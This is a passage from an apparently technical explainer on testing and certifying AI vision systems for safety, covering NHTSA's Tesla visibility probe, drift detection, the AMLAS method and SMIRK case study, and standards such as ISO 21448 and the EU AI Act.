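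Tesla's case rests mainly on improvements. It reported the November 2023 fatal crash on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, but would probably not have changed the other six. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had received it.

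In April 2025, Tesla announced a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. The agency has asked for the tests behind this claim. Better use of the sensor's signal might recover detail lost to glare, but fog removes contrast before the light reaches the camera. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has defended the camera-only design by arguing that radar and cameras can contradict each other. The agency has asked about this too, and has requested material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us".

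The letter also covers how the car and the company communicate with drivers. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of the alert for degraded vision from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asks why, and whether Tesla tested the effect on drivers. The letter also quotes public statements, including a post in which Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Drivers who believe this have less reason to take over in fog, and the system depends on them to do so.

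A more sensitive warning system would catch more cases of degraded vision but also produce more false alarms. The agency has therefore asked Tesla how many warnings were correct and how many were false, and what changes it made, if any, to reduce unnecessary braking. On the day of the letter, the agency closed a separate investigation into false alarms, which covered 695,000 Teslas and concerned unexpected braking. It cited a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

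An engineering analysis can lead to a recall, but opening one doesn't establish that a defect exists. Tesla didn't immediately respond to Bloomberg News's request for comment when the agency upgraded the case, according to TTNews. The July letter gave the company until 12 August 2026 to reply, though it could ask for more time.

Even then, outsiders may learn little from the records, because companies can ask the agency to keep business information confidential. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raises the same problem with redacted crash records. The three crashes involved either FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's older system, so they may not be part of the visibility investigation.

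### Detecting drift

A system that worked well at release can get worse without any change to its software, for example, when cameras age, a hospital buys a new scanner, or a city replaces its street lights. Distribution shift that develops during use is usually called drift.

The quickest checks need no ground truth. They compare recent images, or the model's answers, with a reference period. One common measure is the population stability index (PSI). The tester sorts images into groups, such as dark, medium and bright, and calculates

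PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) · ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

where pᵢ is a group's share in the reference period and qᵢ its share now. Suppose the shares were 20, 60 and 20%, and are now 40, 50 and 10%. The index is 0.23. A rule of thumb treats values between 0.1 and 0.25 as a moderate shift and higher values as a large one, so an engineer should find out why the images have become darker.

A large change in the index may have a harmless cause, such as the arrival of winter. It is more dangerous when a serious hazard becomes more common and the index barely moves. If thick fog rises from 0.1% to 0.5% of images, for example, the index hardly changes even though the number of foggy encounters has grown fivefold, so testers need to count those encounters separately.

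A running total makes slow changes easier to detect. Suppose an eye clinic's system normally rejects 20% of pictures. Each week, the clinic subtracts 22 from the rejection percentage and adds the result to a total, which never falls below zero. An alarm is raised when the total passes 10 points. If the weekly rates are 25, 26, 24 and 27%, the total is 3, then 7, 9 and 14, so the alarm comes in the fourth week, even though no single week would have looked alarming. The cause might be a dirty lens or a failing lamp, which the clinic can fix without changing the model.

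None of these checks measures accuracy. Measuring it still requires correct labels for a sample of recent images. With 500 randomly chosen images a month, a fall in accuracy from 95% to 90% would usually be obvious, because chance typically shifts the result by only about one percentage point. But a sample of that size would not reveal a rise in missed pedestrians from one in 2,000 encounters to one in 1,000.

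It can also take years to learn whether the software was right. The MASAI trial needed two years of follow-up to count the interval cancers. If a new scanner made the software less accurate, a hospital waiting for interval cancers might not notice until thousands of women had received unreliable results. It could notice sooner by having a second radiologist read a random sample of the low-risk examinations.

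Regulators are still working out how to measure performance in use. In September 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for public comments on how to evaluate AI-enabled medical devices after their release, including how to detect and respond to drift. The request set no new requirements.

### When a change calls for new tests

A new camera, a different threshold or a move to a new country calls for new tests, as retraining does, even if the model's weights stay the same. Tesla's change to its alert didn't need to alter the vision model, but it could still have affected whether drivers braked in time. Tests have to cover whatever a change could affect, which in that case means drivers' reactions.

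Suppose engineers compare the old and new versions of a model on 10,000 stored encounters. The new one corrects 60 of the old one's errors but makes 40 errors that the old one didn't. For a comparison of this kind, statisticians use McNemar's test:

(60 − 40)² / (60 + 40) = 4

Any value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so the new version is probably better overall. But the manufacturer shouldn't release it if most of the 40 new errors involve pedestrians at night and most of the 60 corrections involve parked cars by day. Engineers call the new errors regressions, and NHTSA has asked Tesla how it defines that term, because a company that counts only the net change could record this update as an improvement with no regressions.

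The amount of retesting should depend on the risk of the change. For a small change, engineers can rerun the stored images and inspect every regression, then return to silent running for a few weeks. Removing a sensor, as Tesla did with radar, removes a safeguard that earlier safety calculations may have relied on. The manufacturer then has to recalculate the permitted miss rate and collect new evidence that the system meets it, particularly in fog and glare.

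## What safety certification asks for

A safety certifier approves a whole system for a stated use. The same pedestrian detector, with the same test score, could be good enough for a delivery robot moving at walking pace but far too unreliable for a car at 100 km/h.

To win approval, the manufacturer writes a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for that use. The argument starts from a broad claim, such as "this car is acceptably safe for pedestrians on country roads in daylight", and splits it into smaller claims until each one can rest on a piece of evidence. For the vision model, the smaller claims might be:

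- The model finds pedestrians in time in all but one encounter in 2,000. The evidence is a test with 6,000 encounters and no miss.
- Those encounters are representative of the roads, weather and people in the operational design domain (ODD). The evidence is the record of how the testers chose them.
- The engineers never used the encounters to train or select the model. The evidence is a log of who had access to the images.
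- The car stops in time once the model reports a pedestrian. The evidence comes from track tests.

Only the first claim rests on a score for the model, and that score can't support the claim if the engineers trained the model on the test images. Much of a certifier's work is therefore checking whether each piece of evidence supports the claim above it.

### From hazards to requirements: AMLAS and SMIRK

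*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes how to build the part of a safety case that covers a trained model. The method, from the University of York, has six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At the end of each stage, the engineers write down the argument for it, including assumptions and trade-offs. After a bad result, they may have to return to any earlier stage. The acceptable level of risk is an input to the method, because it has to come from the safety analysis of the whole system.

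The most complete public example is SMIRK, an emergency-braking system for pedestrians. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to the system and published the software, the test data and all 34 documents the method requires. SMIRK exists only in a driving simulator, and they warn that nobody should use it in a real vehicle.

SMIRK's radar detects objects on a collision course. When a collision is less than four seconds away, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A "safety cage" is then meant to filter out objects that only look like a pedestrian. Its main part is a second network that compresses the relevant piece of the image and redraws it. A poor copy suggests that the object is unlike anything in the training data, and SMIRK then ignores it. Otherwise the car brakes at full force.

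At the scoping stage, engineers describe the system and its surroundings and decide which safety requirements the model must meet. For SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system, Borg and colleagues chose very easy conditions: a single-lane country road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, clean sensors, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line. They identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could be fatal, although the driver could still brake. It might also brake when nothing is there ("ghost braking"), which could also be fatal, and the driver could not stop it.

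Hawkins and colleagues allow a less demanding requirement for the model when another sensor or a person backs it up. But engineers also have to consider automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too much, which makes a driver a weaker backup than she seems.

At the requirements stage, the engineers turn each hazard into measurable requirements. Hawkins and colleagues ask for requirements on both performance and robustness, and point out that some errors do more harm than others, even when they count equally as errors. Reading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph does much less harm than reading it as 70 mph. The table shows four of SMIRK's performance requirements, with the results on the verification data.

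| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The percentages in the first row are too low because Borg and colleagues divided by all the images, including those without a pedestrian. With the safety cage, SMIRK found pedestrians in 98.0% of the images that contained them.

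A certifier would first ask where the limits come from. Borg and colleagues took the 93% from an example in the AMLAS guidance and then checked in the simulator that it worked for SMIRK. That is reasonable for a demonstration, but it doesn't connect the 93% to a permitted rate of harm.

Pai shows such a connection for the aircraft warning system that has to spot "no entry" signs. Aviation rules allow a failure with minor effects at most once in 1,000 flight hours. An analysis of the whole system then allows the vision component four failures in 10,000 flights. Since an aircraft meets two such signs on an average flight, the limit for each sign is one in 5,000. Because these steps are written down, a certifier can dispute any of them. Pai also notes that current aviation guidance doesn't explain how to turn a limit like this into a valid requirement for the model, a gap his own method fills.

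### Data, training and verification

Under AMLAS, the data must be relevant to where the model will be used, complete, accurately labelled and balanced. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the risk of unbalanced data with a model for predicting kidney failure, for which 93.6% of the training data came from men.

SMIRK's data contain eight simulated people and five plain shapes, such as cones and cubes. Each person appears in 616 scenarios that vary the person's speed, direction and distance. To balance the data, Borg and colleagues compared their simulated people with Swedish accident statistics. Women make up 31% of pedestrians killed by vehicles in Sweden, and the team raised their share to 37.5% in the SMIRK data to reduce the risk of bias.

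AMLAS calls for three separate sets of data: one to develop the model, one for the developers' own tests and one for verification. No simulated person appears in more than one of SMIRK's sets. The developers trained the model on two men and a woman, while the verification set has a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker. Engineers from a different company ran the verification.

At the training stage, the engineers record what they chose and why. For example, the SMIRK team set the confidence above which the system reports a pedestrian at 0.448, which kept false detections within the limit on the development data. On the verification data, the detector alone exceeded that limit, as the table shows, and met it only with the safety cage.

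The cage also made SMIRK miss more people. Within 50 m, the number of images with a missed pedestrian rose from 165 to 2,927. Borg and colleagues had split the results into nine overlapping groups, or slices, such as near, far, running, walking, men, women and children, to see whom the system misses. Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 were in the slice for men, and the construction worker is the only man in the verification data. With the cage on, SMIRK missed him in 3.8% of images and the businesswoman in 0.13%.

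The worker's clothes probably looked unlike anything in the training data, and the cage is built to reject such inputs. Borg and colleagues comment on the slice for children, where the detector had trouble at long range, but not on the slice for this worker. His may be the more serious problem, because all the additional misses happened within 50 m, and once the cage has rejected an object, SMIRK ignores it for the rest of the encounter. As with the reflective strips in the IIHS track tests, the person at risk is wearing clothes meant to protect him.

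The last row of the table contains another problem. Borg and colleagues first require that at most 1% of five-image runs have two or more misses, but they later report the result of 2.3% as a pass against a limit of 3%. They conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but it fails this one as first written. Few manufacturers publish enough for an outsider to notice such a discrepancy, and a certifier needs the same access to requirements and raw counts that Borg and colleagues gave the public.

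The test is also smaller than its 208,884 verification images suggest, because they come from only 1,888 scenarios, of which 1,848 contain a pedestrian. Even if SMIRK had found the pedestrian in time in every one, and the scenarios were independent, the rule of three would show only that the miss rate is below about one in 600, with 95% confidence. The scenarios are far from independent, because they use three simulated people in near-identical surroundings.

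### Deployment, and what SMIRK's safety case leaves out

At the deployment stage, engineers put the model into the full system and test whether the system meets its safety requirements. Borg and colleagues identified 2,430 combinations of starting position, distance, appearance, speed and direction. They ran 25 scenarios that together covered every pair of values and 13 more with plain shapes, then repeated them with small random changes.

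SMIRK never braked for a shape, and in all 25 of the original pedestrian scenarios it began to brake as soon as the radar signalled an imminent collision. It still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one, she started 15 m away, and the car slowed from 11 m/s to 3.1 m/s before hitting her. In the other, she started 20 m away and ran towards the car, which slowed only from 16 m/s to 15.99 m/s before impact.

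Both runs count as passes, because the requirement is to start braking when a collision is imminent, not to avoid it. Some collisions are unavoidable, but that doesn't seem to explain the faster impact. By the stopping-distance formula Vassilev and colleagues used, a car that braked fully from 20 m away would have slowed to about 6 m/s, even with the pedestrian running towards it. A certifier should ask why the impact was faster, since the brakes may have acted late or the scenario may have begun closer than its description suggests.

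AMLAS also requires a log of known errors, so that the engineers of other parts of the car can allow for them. SMIRK's log includes missed pedestrians at the edge of the picture. The system missed them in 22% of the verification images that showed someone there. Such images make up only 0.5% of the verification set, so these errors barely affect the average, but a pedestrian who steps into the road from the side has to pass through the edge of the picture first.

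Borg and colleagues acknowledge that their safety case has wide limits. The simulated scenes contain only scripted objects, so the detector never had to ignore a signpost or a bush. All the pedestrians have the same radar signature. The safety case excludes deliberate attacks and covers a car with only one assistance system, while real cars have many that interact. Borg and colleagues expect the data and deployment stages to change most for a real vehicle.

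### What the main standards ask of perception evidence

Carmakers have long followed ISO 26262, which covers faults such as a broken sensor or a software error. But a vision model can be dangerous even when nothing is broken, for example when low sun hides a pedestrian from a camera that is working as designed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards of this kind. It was still a draft when Borg and colleagues began their work.

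Under ISO 21448, engineers list the conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, such as glare or an unusual posture, and judge whether the car's response is acceptable. They test the scenarios they already know to be hazardous, then look for unknown ones and estimate how likely the car is to meet one they haven't found. If the remaining risk is too high, they have to change the system.

Altered images and staged tests work well for known scenarios because the tester can choose the condition. They are much less useful for finding unknown scenarios, which requires collected images, silent running and field use. The standard also covers misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee, such as a driver who stops watching the road, but it excludes deliberate attacks.

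ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies this approach to AI in road vehicles. It adds requirements for datasets, for the training and testing of models, and for an argument that ties the evidence together. As a "publicly available specification", it has a lower status than a full ISO standard. The American standard UL 4600, first published in 2020, is for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It mainly requires a safety case that an independent assessor can examine. It sets no pass marks for the vehicle's performance, so the manufacturer has to propose and defend its own.

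Pai explains that aviation regulators limit the probability of failure for hardware, but for software they require a development process that is stricter the more harm a failure could do. He expects them to ask for both when a component is a trained model. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), the European aviation agency's first usable guidance covers machine learning that assists a human. The agency extended it in 2024 to systems that share tasks with a human, and opened a consultation on more detailed rules in November 2025.

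Many countries apply United Nations regulations to automated driving. Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep their lane on motorways without the driver's constant attention. The approval authority examines the manufacturer's safety documents and has the car tested on a track and on public roads. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum has also drafted a broader regulation for automated driving, based on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring after release.

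### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many uses of face recognition. These systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime, and be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Cars and aircraft remain under their own approval rules, but the European Commission must take these requirements into account when it updates those rules.

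The high-risk duties don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws.

*Lost in Vagueness* criticises Article 15 for setting goals without measures or thresholds. A provider can't tell from the text how much accuracy its system may lose in fog, or whether the article covers fog. European standards are supposed to supply the details, but in 2025 the only international robustness standard the EU had adopted was a general overview of methods for neural networks. That standard describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which is impossible for a camera because it needs light.

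The draft standard prEN 18229-2 is meant to set requirements for accuracy and robustness. If the Commission accepts it, a provider that follows it will be presumed to meet the matching parts of Article 15. The standard has to cover every kind of AI system, and a single threshold would suit few of them.

*Lost in Vagueness* argues that no general threshold could work, because a robustness claim has to specify which aspect of performance must hold steady and against which changes. A shop may accept more false alarms to catch more thieves, while a video filter for children should block harmless videos rather than let a harmful one through. The paper proposes general standards for shared principles, separate standards for each field, and a public collection of methods that providers can add to.

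Somebody has to choose the thresholds, and a provider that sets its own limit can pick one that its product already meets. A regulator can set a precise limit when the use is narrow enough. For example, the US braking standard FMVSS 127 requires that the car not touch the mannequin at the speeds tested. That rule took years of work on one function, and it still does not cover rain. Until equally specific standards exist for other uses, a certifier should at least make the provider fix each limit before the test and derive it from the harm that an error would cause.

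### Attempts to certify the AI itself

Some organisations have tried to define tests for AI models that would work across industries. Confiance.ai, a French research programme, has developed a procedure that Awadid and Robert, in *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, describe as follows:

1. The engineers state the largest acceptable change in the model's performance for a given strength of disturbance, such as a certain amount of blur.
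2. They choose a tool that can produce the disturbance. The programme's own tools cover noise, blur and dead pixels, and one of them runs adversarial attacks from the ART library.
3. They apply the disturbance to the test images and compare the model's results with those on the unaltered images.
4. If the change is within the limit, the model meets the requirement. If it is slightly over, they can weaken the disturbance until the model passes. If it is far over, they stop and report the failure.

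Setting the limit first is good practice, but the option to weaken the disturbance should be used carefully. Suppose a camera that inspects welds may lose at most three points of accuracy under the vibration of its machine, and it loses four. The engineers may find that it loses only three at 80% of the vibration. That result is useful if they can mount the camera firmly enough to reduce the vibration to that level. Otherwise, the camera has failed.

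Comparing a model's accuracy with its accuracy on unaltered images can favor weaker models, because one that falls from 60% to 59% passes more easily than one that falls from 99% to 95%. The procedure therefore needs a separate limit on errors. Awadid and Robert report that companies tried the procedure on weld inspection, visual checks in industry and demand forecasting, but the results are confidential, so outsiders can't judge how well it works.

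A Swiss project has built a full certification scheme with CertX, a certification company. In *AI Assessment in Practice*, Forster, Schilling and colleagues drew on 38 laws, standards and guidelines to write a list of objectives, each with one or more "means of compliance". Each means can be a process, a document or a technical test, and the team identified 95 methods for the tests. The applicant first assesses the system's risk, and the certifier then checks that assessment.

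The list has 36 objectives for reliability and 62 for human oversight, but only two for safety. One published objective is for the applicant to define performance measures. The means of compliance include stating the expected performance and justifying the choice of measures. A certifier can check that the applicant has done this, but the objective doesn't set a minimum acceptable performance. For a pedestrian detector, that minimum would still have to come from a safety case for the car.

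Forster and colleagues also observe that developers built robustness toolboxes such as ART largely without regard to certification, so it is unclear whether their results can demonstrate compliance. France's national testing laboratory, LNE, avoids this question by certifying how a company develops its models. A sound development process makes careless errors less likely, but it can still produce a model that fails in some conditions, such as at dusk.

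### Matching each test to a claim

A certifier can use the table below to check whether a manufacturer has claimed more than a test supports. The table assumes that the test is large enough and that its images and scenarios match the ODD.

| Test | Claim it can support | Claim it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attack on image files | These attacks, within this budget, succeed on a stated share of images | Errors are rare in ordinary use |
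| Mathematical certificate | No change within the budget alters the model's answer for these images | The answer is correct, or will hold in rain |
| Software-altered images | The model copes with the simulated condition up to a stated severity | The model fails at a stated rate in the real condition |
| Collected images | The model misses at most a stated share of encounters in each condition | The car reacts in time |
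| Closed-loop simulation | The model's errors don't build up into a hazard in the simulated scenarios | The car is safe in situations that nobody simulated |
| Staged test of the whole system | The system reacts correctly in the conditions tested | The system is equally safe in other conditions |
| Staged attack on the whole system | A known physical attack works, or fails, at a stated rate | No other attack will work |
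| Silent running | The model errs at a stated rate at this site | People respond well to its output |
| Trial or limited release | The system and its users cause dangerous events at no more than a stated rate | Events too rare for the trial are under control |
| Monitoring after release | Earlier claims still hold | The system was safe to release |

Most safety cases need several kinds of evidence. To argue that a car brakes for pedestrians in fog, a manufacturer could use simulated fog to find the visibility at which the detector starts to fail, images collected in real fog to measure its miss rate above that visibility, and track tests to show that the car stops. A score on simulated fog alone, however good, would not establish the miss rate in real fog or show that the car stops.

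Hawkins and colleagues accept mathematical proofs as a form of verification, but ask engineers to express limits on pixel changes in terms relevant to the system, such as steering angle error.

### When to require adversarial tests

Adversarial tests belong mainly in the security part of the case. ISO 21448 does not cover attacks, and carmakers deal with them under separate cybersecurity rules, including UN Regulation No. 155. The EU AI Act also treats adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err, as a cybersecurity matter. It requires providers of high-risk systems to take measures against them where appropriate.

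A certifier should require adversarial tests when somebody could gain from fooling the system and has a practical way to do it. The tests should use the same route as the attacker. An online identity check that accepts uploaded photographs lets the attacker control every pixel, so attacks on image files are realistic, and robust accuracy under a suitable perturbation limit is direct evidence. At a border gate with its own camera, the attacker controls only their appearance. The certifier should ask for tests of the complete gate using masks and printed glasses, with enough attempts to show that the rate of successful impostors does not exceed the permitted rate.

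Road signs are a less clear case. Anyone can put a sticker on one, but few people gain from it, and most of the attacks that Wang and colleagues tried on commercial cars failed. Certifiers could reasonably require staged tests of the published attacks on the whole car, rather than a robust-accuracy score for its sign detector, and require new tests when researchers publish stronger attacks.

A certifier has no reason to set a minimum robust accuracy for a robot in a locked warehouse. The robot's engineers may still want to run attacks to look for weaknesses, and they should add any weakness they confirm with a real camera to the list of hazards.
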